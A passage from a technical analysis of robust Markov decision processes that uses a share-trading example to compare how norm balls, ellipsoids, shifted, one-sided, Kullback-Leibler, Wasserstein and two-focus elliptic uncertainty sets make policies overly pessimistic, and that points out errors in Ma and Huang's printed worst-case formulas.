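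If every available action kept the trader in this market, all would carry the same penalty, and the lower value would not affect the choice between them. But if the trader can leave and earn nothing from then on, leaving is worth 0 with no penalty, so it looks better than staying forever. If buying really causes the shift d in each period, staying is worth 5 + 7.2 = 12.2. A trader who leaves gives this up because of a shift that never happens. Accumulated penalties are therefore most dangerous where some action ends the task or leads to a state without uncertainty.

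### Ma and Huang's example with five prices

In Ma and Huang's five-price example, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2ε contains both the plausible upward shift u₁ = (ε, ε, −2ε, 0, 0) and the implausible downward shift u₂ = (0, 0, −2ε, ε, ε). They conclude from this example that symmetry may make policies too conservative.

The example doesn't assign values to the next states, which are needed to identify the worst perturbation. Suppose the values, from the highest price to the lowest, are (10, 8, 6, 4, 2). Then u₁ raises the expected value by 6ε and u₂ lowers it by 6ε. The worst perturbation in the ball is (−2ε, −2ε, 0, 2ε, 2ε), which moves probability from the two highest prices to the two lowest and lowers the expected value by 24ε. Excluding only u₂ would therefore leave the worst case unchanged.

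Point symmetry explains only part of this penalty. Any point-symmetric set that contains u₁ also contains −u₁, so its penalty is at least 6ε. The smallest such convex set, the line segment from −u₁ to u₁, has a penalty of exactly 6ε. The remaining 18ε comes from perturbations in other directions, which the ball includes because its definition doesn't use the order of the prices.

The second trader's situation makes the distinction clearer. With the values reversed to (2, 4, 6, 8, 10), the real shift u₁ is harmful and costs 6ε. Point symmetry is now harmless, as before, but the ball still subtracts 24ε, four times the real cost. In the three-price example the ball was exactly right for the second trader. Here it is too pessimistic for both. Other norms reduce the excess without removing it, even if we choose the smallest ball that contains u₁:

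| Ball | Smallest radius that includes u₁ | Penalty | Penalty divided by the cost of u₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ₁ | 4ε | 16ε | 2.7 |
| ℓ₂ | 2.45ε | 15.5ε | 2.6 |
| ℓ∞ | 2ε | 24ε | 4 |

### Why the excess grows with the number of next states

This second kind of excess tends to grow with the number of next states, n. For the ℓ₂ ball, ordinary geometry gives the rate. Let d be a known shift, now over n next states, and let w be the list of next-state values after subtracting their mean. The smallest ℓ₂ ball around the nominal model that contains d has radius ‖d‖, so its penalty is ‖d‖ × ‖w‖. The shift itself changes the expected value by

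Σ d(s′) w(s′) = ‖d‖ × ‖w‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between d and w. The penalty is therefore 1/|cos θ| times as large as the real change. They are equal only if d and w lie along the same line. This was the case in the three-price example, where d = (0.1, 0, −0.1) and w = (4, 0, −4).

Both lists sum to zero, so they lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. Suppose w is equally likely to point in any direction in that space. If we draw n − 1 perpendicular axes, one of them along d, the squared cosines of the angles between w and the axes add up to 1. Since all directions are equally likely, each squared cosine averages 1/(n − 1). A typical size for cos θ is thus 1/√(n − 1), and the penalty is about √(n − 1) times the loss the shift could typically cause. With 101 next states, that is ten times. In half of the possible orientations, the shift actually helps, but the ball still imposes the full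 penalty.

Values that depend on a price usually rise or fall steadily with it rather than pointing in a random direction, and a large purchase moves probability along the same price scale. Suppose the values are evenly spaced from the lowest price to the highest, all prices are equally likely, and the purchase moves a small, equal amount of probability from each price to the next one up. Every price between the two ends gains as much probability as it loses, so d is non-zero only at the lowest and highest prices. The table compares the resulting excess with the random case.

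| Next states | Penalty ÷ typical cost, random values | Penalty ÷ cost, evenly spaced values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 101 | 10 | 4.1 |
| 1,001 | 31.6 | 12.9 |

The order of the prices reduces the excess, but the excess still grows roughly as the square root of n. The ℓ₂ ball is too large because it allows the full length of the known shift in every direction, including the many in which nobody expects the environment to move. Ma and Huang also warn that ℓp balls can make policies too conservative in high dimensions, and attribute this to the balls' "axis-aligned geometry". That cannot be the whole explanation, because the ℓ₂ ball is round and has no preferred axes.

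Research on estimation errors has found a similar square-root factor. Gupta (2015), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, considers an unknown distribution described by k parameters. Analysts commonly build the uncertainty set as a confidence region, which contains all k parameters at once with, say, 95% probability. A decision-maker needs only a weaker guarantee, that each decision acceptable under every model in the set is, with 95% probability, acceptable in reality. Gupta proves that, with plenty of data, the smallest convex set giving this weaker guarantee can be smaller than a confidence region by a factor that grows at least as fast as √k. The result covers constraints that are concave in the unknown parameters, including constraints on expected values when the parameters are the probabilities themselves. For some constraints outside this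 class, the advantage disappears.

*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) makes the same criticism of robust MDPs and obtains better policies with the same guarantee by adjusting the size and position of the sets. Both papers deal with errors from limited data, where the analyst doesn't know which way the estimate is wrong. They support the argument that a set can be needlessly large in many dimensions, but their improvements don't depend on knowing the direction of a shift.

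## What else makes robust policies too pessimistic?

A robust policy can be too cautious even if its uncertainty set has the right shape in every state. The set's radius may be too large, the adversary may be able to combine worst cases that never occur together, or the set may include transitions that cannot happen.

### A radius that is too large

A norm ball's penalty is proportional to its radius, so the radius should be no larger than the errors it has to cover. Errors from limited data shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halves the radius needed to cover them. The shift caused by a trader's own buying doesn't shrink with more historical data.

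Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) show in *Robust Markov Decision Process* that a larger radius can abruptly lower a robust policy's return under the nominal model. In their medical example, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high drug dose for a patient in one of five states of health. They scale the rewards so that the best policy for the nominal model has a return of 100 under that model, and they vary the radius τ, the largest error allowed in any one probability. In one of their two uncertainty sets, the robust policy's return under the nominal model is still 100 when τ is 0.05, but falls to 92.92 when τ is 0.07. In exchange for this loss of 7.08, the worst-case return rises by 0.55, from 41.74 to 42.29.

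### Worst cases that never occur together

Rectangularity lets the adversary choose the worst probabilities separately in each state. Suppose a trader owns shares half the time and is short the other half. The adversary can make a fall more likely when the trader owns shares and a rise more likely when the trader is short, for a penalty of 0.8 each time. If the same shift has to apply in both situations, the gain in one cancels the loss in the other and the average penalty is zero. Both calculations use the same uncertainty ball in each state.

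Goyal and Grand-Clement limit the adversary's freedom with a factor model. A factor wᵢ is a probability distribution over next states, and the transition probabilities for every state and action are a mixture of the same r factors:

P(s′|s,a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s,a) wᵢ(s′)

The weights uᵢ are known and add up to 1, and the adversary chooses each factor from its own set. Because states share factors, a change in one factor alters the transitions out of several states. In the medical example, a factor might represent genetics or demographics. Goyal and Grand-Clement prove that the best robust policy can be computed efficiently if the adversary chooses the factors independently.

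They compare this model with an s-rectangular set on the medical example and on a machine that wears out and needs repair. They then draw 10,000 random models near the nominal one and average each policy's return. With τ at 0.09 and independent errors in the probabilities, the factor-model policy averages 73.8 in the medical example, against 64.9 for the s-rectangular policy. For the machine, the averages are 97.6 and 95.8, but there the factor-model policy is the same as the nominal policy, so the comparison is between a non-robust policy and a robust one.

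Later work casts doubt on whether the shared factors caused the improvement. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that a factor set has the same robust values as the smallest rectangular set that contains it, provided that rewards don't depend on the next state. The reason is that the adversary wants each factor to give as low an expected next-step value as possible. The same choice of factor does this for every state, so having to use it everywhere costs the adversary nothing. (The factor model does not capture the trader who alternates between owning and shorting, because the two situations lead to different next states and therefore use different factors.)

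The two sets in the experiments also differ in size, which probably explains most of the gap. For the machine, which has ten states and two actions, the factor set allows the probabilities for each action to change by a total of at most √10 τ. The s-rectangular set allows √20 τ for both actions together, and the adversary can use all of it on the action that the policy takes, which is 1.41 times the factor set's limit. With τ at 0.07, the worst-case loss of the nominal policy is 11.44 under the s-rectangular set and 7.79 under the factor set, a ratio of 1.47.

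*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta et al., 2025) puts a single ℓp ball around the whole transition table, so a larger error in one state leaves less room for errors in the others. For p = 2, the paper shows that the smallest s-rectangular set containing this ball has a larger volume, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of states. Most of the extra volume lies near the corners, where the errors are large in every state at once.

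However, the penalty depends on how far the set extends, not on its volume. In ten dimensions, a cube has about 400 times the volume of the largest ball inside it, but its corners are only √10, or 3.2, times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. The same holds for returns. Let n(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, and b(s,a) the radius there. For small radii, the formulas of Kumar and colleagues make the total penalty approximately

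γ κ_q(V) Σ n(s,a) b(s,a)

The rectangular set allows b(s,a) = β everywhere, so the sum is β Σ n(s,a). The shared ℓ₂ ball requires the squares of the radii to add up to at most β², which limits the sum to β√(Σ n(s,a)²). If the policy uses N state-action pairs, the rectangular penalty is therefore at most √N times as large. With 100 equally visited pairs, the factor is ten, which is large but far from exponential.

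A shared budget would change our trader's decision. Suppose the trader decides once, in one of three equally likely market conditions, each with the probabilities and values of the share-price example. If a single ℓ₂ ball of radius 0.141 covers all three conditions, the penalty for always buying falls from 0.8 to 0.8/√3, or about 0.46. Buying then has a robust value of 5.54, which is higher than the safe alternative's 5.5.

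But buying causes the shift d in all three conditions, and the shared ball is too small to contain all three shifts at once. The trader who must buy more shares at the next price would also compute 5.54, buy, and receive only 5.2. A shared budget suits errors that are unlikely to be large everywhere at once, such as independent sampling errors. When a shift occurs in every state, a shared budget has the same drawback as a smaller radius.

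### Transitions that cannot happen

If the example also includes a crash that is worth −10 and has a nominal probability of zero, the ℓ₁ ball of radius 0.2 lets the adversary move 0.1 of probability from "up" to the crash. This raises the penalty from 0.8 to 2.0, although the market has not changed.

*On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (2026) avoids this by including in its definition a fixed list of the next states allowed for each state and action. But the list has to be right. A zero probability in a physics simulator may mean that an event is impossible, but in a model fitted to ten years of prices it may mean only that no crash happened in those years.

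Other kinds of set treat unlikely transitions differently. The table gives the penalty for the smallest set of each kind that contains the expected shift d.

| Set | Three prices | With the impossible crash added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ₁ ball | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Kullback-Leibler set | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Contamination set | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Contamination set, possible next states only | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Wasserstein set | 0.8 | 0.8 |

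A Kullback-Leibler set contains every distribution P for which Σ P(s′) log(P(s′)/P₀(s′)) is at most a chosen limit. This sum is infinite if P gives positive probability to a state that has zero probability under the nominal model, so the set excludes the crash. The set also limits how much very small probabilities can increase. If the crash instead has a nominal probability of 0.001, taken from "down", the worst model in the set raises it only to about 0.005 and the penalty is 0.83, while the ℓ₁ ball can raise it to 0.101. The set isn't point-symmetric, but this doesn't help our trader. "Up" and "down" have the same nominal probability, so d and −d have the same divergence, about 0.041, and the set contains both.

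Contamination sets make the problem of impossible transitions worse. With probability R, the next state can be any state, including the crash. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends them for systems that suffer random perturbations, attacks or outliers in the data, where such jumps may be realistic. They are a poor fit for a moderate shift such as d. R must be 0.4 for the set to contain d, because d reduces the probability of "down" by 40%.

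The only effect of these sets is to reduce the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − R). With γ = 0.9 and R = 0.4, the discount factor falls to 0.54, which shortens the effective horizon from 10 steps to about 2. Researchers disagree about whether this simplicity is a strength. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) takes it as a sign that the sets have limited applicability. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) uses it to solve problems with constraints, assuming there is a "fail state" whose value is always zero.

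A contamination set lies inside the total-variation ball of radius R, which is the ℓ₁ ball of radius 2R. The total-variation ball is therefore more conservative, since a larger set can only lower the worst-case value. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) notes the inclusion but concludes that the total-variation ball is less conservative. For R = 0.2 in the three-price example, the penalty is 0.8 for the contamination set and 1.6 for the total-variation ball.

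A Wasserstein set limits the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. If neighbouring prices are one step apart, d moves 0.1 by two steps, for a total of 0.2. Suppose the crash lies four steps below "flat", consistent with its value. The adversary may move probability there, but each step still reduces the value by only 4, so the penalty stays at 0.8.

A Wasserstein set also accounts for the order of the prices. In Ma and Huang's five-price example, the upward shift u₁ moves the distribution a Wasserstein distance of 3ε. The values are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, so each step changes the value by 2, and the smallest Wasserstein set containing u₁ has a penalty of 6ε. This is only the part of the norm balls' penalty that comes from point symmetry. It remains because moving probability down the scale covers the same distance as moving it up. The analyst must also decide how far apart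 the states are, and the penalty is large wherever the value drops sharply between nearby states.

None of these sets addresses the other two causes of excess pessimism. Analysts normally build a separate set for each state and action, so the sets remain rectangular, and each still needs a radius or limit.

### Averaging, soft penalties and excluding models

Another option is to average over models instead of planning for the worst case. A Bayesian analyst assigns each model a probability and chooses the policy with the highest expected return. If d has a probability of 90% and −d has 10%, buying is worth 6.64 to the trader who gains from a rise and 5.36 to the one who must buy more. Only the first trader buys, so both choose correctly.

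For a single step, this is the same as replacing the nominal model with the average model. It uses the direction of the shift but guarantees nothing if the unlikely model is true, in which case the first trader gets 5.2. Domain randomisation, which trains a policy in many randomly varied simulators, applies the same idea to robots. Percentile optimisation, which Goyal and Grand-Clement attribute to Erick Delage and Shie Mannor, is a compromise. It maximises the return that the policy achieves with, say, 95% probability over the possible models.

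Soft penalties keep the adversary but replace the limit on the set with a charge. The adversary may choose any model, but λ times its divergence from the nominal model is added to the value that the adversary is trying to minimise. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the result is

−λ log Σ P₀(s′) exp(−V(s′)/λ)

For large λ, this is approximately the expected value minus 1/(2λ) times the variance. The variance in the example is 8, so λ = 10 gives a penalty of about 0.4 and a value of 5.6. Unlike κ_q, the variance gives little weight to improbable states unless their values are extreme. But it doesn't change when the values change sign, so both traders compute 5.6 and buy, which is a mistake for the second trader.

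*On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang and Hong) keeps the worst case but excludes implausible models. Its "adjacent" set is a contamination set in which the arbitrary distribution may put probability only on neighbouring states, those that at least one action can reach from the current state in the nominal model. The paper's tests on the cliff task sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one. If R is at least the probability of replacement, both the ordinary contamination set and the adjacent set cover this disturbance. The sets then differ only in the impossible jumps that the ordinary set adds, so comparing them gives good evidence that allowing such jumps can spoil a policy.

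The evidence from larger tasks is weaker. There, Hwang and Hong train a second agent to look for bad outcomes and use the states it reaches as the worst case. This method beat the ordinary contamination set in some tests, but they had to build the neural-network version of the contamination method themselves, and it trained poorly. Returns were similar when they replaced the second agent with an untrained one that picked neighbouring states at random, so much of the benefit may come from keeping the perturbations local rather than from finding the worst one. Training took 1.6 to 2.5 times as long as non-robust training, and the non-robust methods could do better when there was no disturbance.

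### Finding the cause

An analyst can find out which cause matters by changing one property of the uncertainty set at a time. This requires a test environment with likely shifts, including some that harm the policy. The analyst first compares the robust and nominal policies there. If the robust policy earns at least as much reward, it is not too conservative relative to the nominal one. Otherwise, the analyst retrains it with a smaller radius, then with a different shape, then with a budget shared across states, each time keeping the set's other properties at their original values.

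Each change must keep the other properties fixed. A new shape should still be only just large enough to contain the expected shift, since otherwise it may only have the effect of a smaller radius. Similarly, a test of coupling should keep the same set of allowed errors within each state, which the comparison by Goyal and Grand-Clement did not do.

The next table applies the procedure to the two traders, the one who gains from a rise and the one who must buy more.

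| Change to the ball | Robust value of buying (gains / must buy) | Return received (gains / must buy) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.2 / 5.2 | 5.5 / 5.5 |
| ℓ₁ radius reduced from 0.2 to 0.12 | 5.52 / 5.52 | 6.8 / 5.2 |
| Kullback-Leibler set containing d | 5.19 / 5.19 | 5.5 / 5.5 |
| ℓ₂ budget shared by three conditions | 5.54 / 5.54 | 6.8 / 5.2 |
| Only shifts in which "up" gains at least as much as "down" | 6 / 5.2 | 6.8 / 5.5 |

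If the test included only the first trader, the smaller radius and the shared budget would look as good as the one-sided set. Testing the second trader shows that those two changes work by removing protection against the real shift. The Kullback-Leibler set also changes the shape but recovers nothing, so the failure of one shape doesn't prove shape doesn't matter.

The analyst should record the robust values as well as the returns, because the pessimism may have more than one cause. With the impossible crash in the model, the ℓ₁ penalty is 2.0. Halving the radius reduces it to 1.0, and excluding the crash reduces it to 0.8. The first trader still doesn't buy after either change alone, so the return stays at 5.5 and both changes appear useless if the analyst looks only at returns. Together they reduce the penalty to 0.4, and the trader buys. The analyst should therefore keep whichever justified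 change raises the robust value most and repeat the test from there.

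## How do ellipsoidal, shifted and one-sided sets change the worst case?

An analyst who expects the environment to move in a known direction can stretch an ℓ₂ ball along that direction, shift its centre, or cut off the opposite side. In each case, the penalty is still the largest value of −u·v over perturbations u in the set, where u·v means Σ u(s′)v(s′). As before, w is the list of next-state values minus their mean, and u·w equals u·v.

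### Stretching the ball

Take an ellipsoid centred on the nominal model, and let a₁, …, aₖ be perpendicular perturbations that reach from its centre to its surface, one along each axis. Every perturbation in the ellipsoid has the form z₁a₁ + … + zₖaₖ, where the squares of the z's add up to at most 1. It changes the expected value by z₁(a₁·v) + … + zₖ(aₖ·v). By Hölder's inequality with p = q = 2, the largest possible loss is

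penalty = √[ (a₁·v)² + … + (aₖ·v)² ]

and the worst perturbation chooses each z in proportion to −a·v. The expression under the root is a quadratic form in v, often written vᵀMv, where the matrix M holds the directions and lengths of the axes. If all the axes have length β, the formula reduces to the ball's penalty, β‖w‖. Replacing v by −v changes the sign of each a·v but not its square, so v and −v still have the same penalty.

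In the share-price example, let the ellipse have half-axes d = (0.1, 0, −0.1) and (0.02, −0.04, 0.02). The dot products of the values (10, 6, 2) with these half-axes are 0.8 and 0, so the penalty is 0.8, the same as for the ball. The penalty is also 0.8 for the values (2, 6, 10). The ellipse therefore doesn't reduce the penalty for either the trader who gains from a rise or the one who must buy more.

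The ellipse does help a trader whose position pays best if the price stays flat, with values (2, 10, 2). Buying is worth 6 under the nominal model, and the shift d doesn't change this because it moves probability between two equally valuable states. The ball subtracts 0.92, which lowers the value of buying to 5.08, below the safe alternative's 5.5. The ellipse subtracts only 0.32, so buying has a robust value of 5.68 and remains the better choice.

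With more next states, the saving also applies to traders whose values follow the price. In the five-price example, the smallest ℓ₂ ball containing the upward shift u₁ has a penalty of 15.5ε, although u₁ lowers the value of the trader it harms by only 6ε. An ellipsoid with u₁ as one half-axis and all the others a third as long has a penalty of 7.7ε, which approaches 6ε as the other half-axes shrink. A centred ellipsoid can thus remove the excess that grows with the number of next states, but not the excess due to point symmetry.

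Some papers call a plain ℓ₂ ball "ellipsoidal", which can mislead. A ball is an ellipsoid with equal axes, but it has none of the advantages above. An ellipsoid with unequal axes needs a matrix or a list of weights inside the norm.

### Moving the centre

Suppose we move a centred set K by a perturbation c, so that every member of the new set is c plus a member of K. The contribution of c to the expected value is the same for all of them, so

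penalty of the moved set = penalty of K − c·v

The term c·v changes sign when v does, unlike the penalty of K. If c is the expected shift, the term raises the robust value for a trader the shift helps and lowers it for a trader the shift harms.

In the robust Bellman equation, the nominal probabilities and c appear only as the sum P₀ + c. Moving the set is therefore the same as correcting the nominal model and centring the set on the corrected model. For example, a disc of radius 0.05 around d has an ordinary penalty of 0.28, which covers errors in the estimate of d. Buying has a robust value of 6 + 0.8 − 0.28 = 6.52 for the trader who gains from a rise and 6 − 0.8 − 0.28 = 4.92 for the one who must buy more. Only the first value exceeds 5.5, so both traders decide correctly.

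Because of this equivalence, if a policy trained with a shifted set beats one trained on the uncorrected nominal model, the correction c alone may explain the gain. A fair test also includes a policy trained on P₀ + c without robustness.

The small disc around d leaves out the nominal model, which is 0.141 from d. An analyst who isn't sure that the shift will occur can centre the disc on d/2 and give it a radius of 0.071. The nominal model and d then lie at opposite ends of a diameter, and the penalty is ½(‖d‖ ‖w‖ − d·v). This is zero for the trader who gains from a rise and 0.8 for the one who must buy more. For each trader, it equals the penalty under the worse of "no shift" and "shift d".

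The set's centre can also differ between actions. For example, it can be d/2 for buying and −d/2 for selling, whereas with norm balls of the same kind, the worst perturbations after buying and selling point the same way.

### Cutting off one side

The simplest one-sided set is a half-ball, which contains the perturbations with ‖u‖₂ ≤ β and u·d ≥ 0. To find its penalty, we split w into a part along d and a part, w_side, at right angles to d.

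If d·v is negative, moving in the permitted direction d harms the trader. The full ball's worst perturbation points partly along d, so it lies in the half-ball and the penalty is still β‖w‖. If d·v is positive, moving along d helps the trader, so the worst perturbation stays on the flat face of the half-ball and the penalty is β‖w_side‖.

Cutting the ball in half works very well with three prices. The values (10, 6, 2) have no sideways part, so the penalty falls from 0.8 to zero, while for (2, 6, 10) it remains 0.8. With five prices, the penalty for the trader who gains from a rise falls only from 15.5ε to 14.3ε, because most of w is at right angles to u₁. With 101 next states and values that point in a random direction, the penalty falls by only about half a percent, even when the shift is favourable. The half-ball excludes the opposite shift but keeps nearly all the sideways perturbations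 that make the full ball too large.

An analyst can cut a thin ellipsoid instead. If d lies along one of its axes, the penalty is the same as for the full ellipsoid when the shift is harmful, and only the part perpendicular to d remains when the shift is favourable.

The set can also use the order of the prices. Suppose it contains only perturbations that move probability upwards, meaning that the total probability above any price level doesn't fall. The product u·v equals the sum, over the gaps between neighbouring prices, of the rise in value across each gap times the increase in probability above it. If the values rise with the price, no term is negative, so the penalty is zero however many prices there are.

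The next table compares the penalties. Each five-price set contains u₁, and the ellipsoids have the proportions given above.

| Set | Gains from a rise, 3 prices | Must buy more, 3 prices | Profits if flat, 3 prices | Gains from a rise, 5 prices | Must buy more, 5 prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ₂ ball | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 15.5ε | 15.5ε |
| Centred ellipsoid | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 7.7ε | 7.7ε |
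| Ball centred on half the shift | 0 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 4.7ε | 10.7ε |
| Half-ball | 0 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 14.3ε | 15.5ε |
| Half-ellipsoid | 0 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 4.8ε | 7.7ε |
| Upward moves within the ball | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 15.5ε |
| Real cost of the shift | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −6ε | 6ε |

With five prices, shifting the ball helps the trader who gains from a rise much more than cutting it in half does, mainly because the shifted ball has half the radius, so its sideways perturbations are also smaller. The upward-only set is best for this trader, but the other trader still faces the original ball's full penalty.

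Interval sets can be one-sided too. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes models that give each transition probability a lower and an upper limit. The limits need not be equally far from the nominal value. For instance, "up" could lie between 0.25 and 0.35 and "down" between 0.15 and 0.25, with "flat" fixed at 0.5. To find the worst model, a program gives every next state its lower limit and then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the least valuable state. The remaining 0.1 goes to "down" for the trader who gains from a rise, which restores the nominal model, and to "up" for the trader who must buy more, which produces the shift d. The robust values are 6 for the first trader and 5.2 for the second.

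Limits learned from data are often lopsided for purely statistical reasons. If a transition never occurs in 20 observations, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a probability, runs from 0 to about 0.17. It extends only upwards from the estimate of 0 because a probability cannot be negative, so its asymmetry is not evidence of which way the environment will shift after deployment.

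With any of these shapes, the best policy can still be deterministic as long as the set is (s,a)-rectangular. In *Beyond discounted returns*, Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) also study Blackwell optimal policies, which remain optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Such a policy doesn't always exist, but they prove that one does if simple enough functions define the set. The polynomial inequalities that define the ellipsoids, half-balls and intervals above are simple enough.

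### Ma and Huang's elliptic sets

Ma and Huang presented a different construction at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. The analyst chooses reference perturbations f₁, …, f_N, called foci, for each state and action. The set contains every perturbation whose distances to the foci add up to at most a bound B:

‖u − f₁‖ + … + ‖u − f_N‖ ≤ B, with the entries of u summing to zero

The distance can come from any norm. With one focus at zero, the set is a norm ball of radius B. With two foci and Euclidean distance, it is an ellipse, the set of points whose distances to the foci add up to at most a fixed limit.

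A set with two foci is always point-symmetric about the midpoint between them, although Ma and Huang call these sets non-symmetric. Reflecting a perturbation through the midpoint swaps its distances to the two foci and leaves their sum unchanged. Foci at d and −d would therefore give a set centred on the nominal model, with the same penalty for v and −v. The asymmetry comes from placing the foci so that their midpoint is away from the nominal model, which makes the two-focus set a shifted set.

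A natural choice puts one focus at zero (no shift) and the other at the expected shift d. If B is larger than the distance between them, the set contains both foci and every smaller shift in the direction of d.

To derive the ellipse for p = 2, we measure perturbations from the midpoint d/2. Let α be the distance moved along d and ξ the distance moved sideways. Let h be half the length of d, and let a = B/2. On the boundary,

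√[(α + h)² + ξ²] + √[(α − h)² + ξ²] = 2a

If we move the second root to the right-hand side and square, most terms cancel and the second root turns out to equal a − αh/a. Squaring again gives

α²/a² + ξ²/(a² − h²) = 1

This is an ellipse with a half-axis of a along d and a half-axis of √(a² − h²) in every sideways direction. Its penalty is that of a centred ellipsoid minus d·v/2, the term for moving the centre. After simplification,

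penalty = ½ { √[ (B² − ‖d‖²) ‖w‖² + (d·v)² ] − d·v }

A program can compute this in one pass through the next-state values, so the method keeps the main practical advantage of norm balls. As B approaches ‖d‖, the ellipse shrinks to the line segment from zero to d. The penalty then becomes zero if the shift is favourable and equals the loss the shift causes if it is harmful.

In the three-price example with B = 0.2, B² − ‖d‖² is 0.02 and ‖w‖² is 32. For the values (10, 6, 2), d·v is 0.8 and the penalty is ½(√1.28 − 0.8), or about 0.17, so buying has a robust value of 5.83. For (2, 6, 10), d·v is −0.8, the penalty is 0.97 and the robust value is 5.03. Both traders therefore choose correctly between buying and the safe alternative.

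The ellipse reaches from −0.21d to 1.21d, so it includes a small move in the wrong direction and a shift a fifth larger than predicted. The smallest centred ball that contains it has a radius of 0.171 and gives both traders a robust value of 5.03. Replacing that ball with the ellipse leaves the robust value unchanged for the trader who must buy more and raises it by 0.8 for the other trader.

B determines both how far the ellipse extends beyond the foci and how wide it is sideways, so the analyst cannot choose these separately. In the example, the ellipse extends 0.029 beyond each focus but 0.071 to each side. With many next states, the sideways width again dominates. If B has the same ratio to the length of the shift in the five-price example, 1.41, the penalties are 5.3ε for the trader who gains from a rise and 11.3ε for the one who must buy more. Reducing the ratio to 1.1 lowers them to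 1.6ε and 7.6ε, but the ellipse then extends only 5% beyond the expected shift.

B also has a lower limit, because the set is empty if B is smaller than the distance between two foci. Ma and Huang instead assume that all values of B below some positive number give valid probabilities. In the three-price example, B must be at least 0.141 for the set to contain anything and at most about 0.495 for it to contain only valid distributions. The components of each focus should sum to zero, since otherwise the focus lies outside the plane of permitted perturbations and the formula above doesn't apply. Ma and Huang acknowledge that their sets, like norm balls, may give positive probability to transitions impossible under the nominal model.

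### Errors in the explicit solutions

Ma and Huang's revision of 23 January 2026 gives explicit worst perturbations for one focus with any p, and for two foci with p = 1 or p = 2. The two-focus solution for p = 2 is correct and gives the robust values 5.83 and 5.03. The other two solutions contain errors.

With one focus, the printed solution has a plus sign where it needs a minus. It reads

u* = f₁ + β sign(v − m) |v − m|^(q−1) / ‖v − m‖q^(q−1)

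where β is the radius, m is the number that makes ‖v − m‖q smallest, and the operations apply to each entry separately. For a disc of radius 0.141 around the nominal model and the values (10, 6, 2), this gives u* = d, which raises the value of buying by 0.8. The worst perturbation is −d. A program that used the formula as printed would plan for the best model in the set.

The error for two foci with p = 1 is harder to see, and it matters more because Ma and Huang's trading experiments use this case. Their solution starts at the midpoint between the foci, subtracts (B − ‖f₁ − f₂‖₁)/2 from the entry of the most valuable next state, and adds the same amount to the entry of the least valuable. With foci 0 and d and B = 0.24, the midpoint is (0.05, 0, −0.05) and the amount is 0.02. For next-state values (10, 6, 2), the result is (0.03, 0, −0.03), which raises the value of buying by 0.24.

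The perturbation (−0.01, 0, 0.01) is worse than the printed solution. Its ℓ₁ distance is 0.02 from zero and 0.22 from d, for a total of exactly 0.24, so it is in the set, and it lowers the value by 0.08. The printed solution's location is also suspicious. Grand-Clément and colleagues point out that a set's extreme points always include a worst model, but the printed solution, (0.03, 0, −0.03), has summed distances of only 0.2 and lies well inside the set.

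To find the right answer, we can look at each next state separately. If an entry of u lies between the corresponding entries of the two foci, its distances to them add up to the gap between them. If it lies outside that interval, the sum grows by 2 for each unit of distance from the interval. The condition on u therefore says that the entries may lie outside their intervals by a total of at most

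r = (B − ‖f₁ − f₂‖₁)/2

The set is a box plus an ℓ₁ ball of radius r, restricted to perturbations that sum to zero. In the example, the box lets "up" gain between 0 and 0.1, lets "down" lose between 0 and 0.1, and leaves "flat" unchanged, and r is 0.02.

As in the derivation for norm balls, we can subtract any number m from all the values. If we ignore the sum-to-zero condition for a moment, the worst point of the box puts each entry at the worse end of its interval, and the worst point of the ball puts all of r on the entry furthest from m. Ignoring the condition can only increase the loss, so each m gives an upper limit on the penalty. By linear programming duality, the lowest of these limits is exact. With foci 0 and d,

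penalty = min over m of { Σ max[0, −d(s′)(v(s′) − m)] + r max |v(s′) − m| }

where the sum and the second maximum run over the next states. As a function of m, the expression consists of straight pieces that meet only at the next-state values and at the midpoint of the highest and lowest. A program can therefore find the minimum by trying those points.

For (10, 6, 2), the best m is 6. The box contributes nothing and the ball contributes 0.02 × 4, so the penalty is 0.08. For (2, 6, 10), the box contributes 0.8 and the penalty is 0.88.

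| p = 1, foci 0 and d, B = 0.24 | Gains from a rise | Must buy more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust value of buying, correct | 5.92 | 5.12 |
| Robust value of buying, printed formula | 6.24 | 5.44 |
| Real value after the shift d | 6.8 | 5.2 |

The printed formula thus promises the trader who must buy more 5.44, while the real shift leaves only 5.2. The cause is a missing absolute value in the proof. One term should contain the distance of each next state's value from m, but the printed term contains the signed difference. The proof then places most entries in the middle of their intervals, where they would belong only if the corresponding value happened to equal m. (The main text also gives one multiplier a negative sign, which the appendix corrects. Taken literally, the main text's version would always return the midpoint.)

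The printed formula gives the exact penalty for a different set, an ℓ₁ ball of radius B − ‖f₁ − f₂‖₁ centred on the midpoint between the foci. In the example, this ball has a radius of 0.04, but the nominal model and d are each at an ℓ₁ distance of 0.1 from its centre. A policy trained with the formula is therefore robust around half the expected shift, but has no guarantee if there is no shift or if the full shift occurs. If the two foci coincide, the ball is instead too large, with twice the correct radius.

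### The general case

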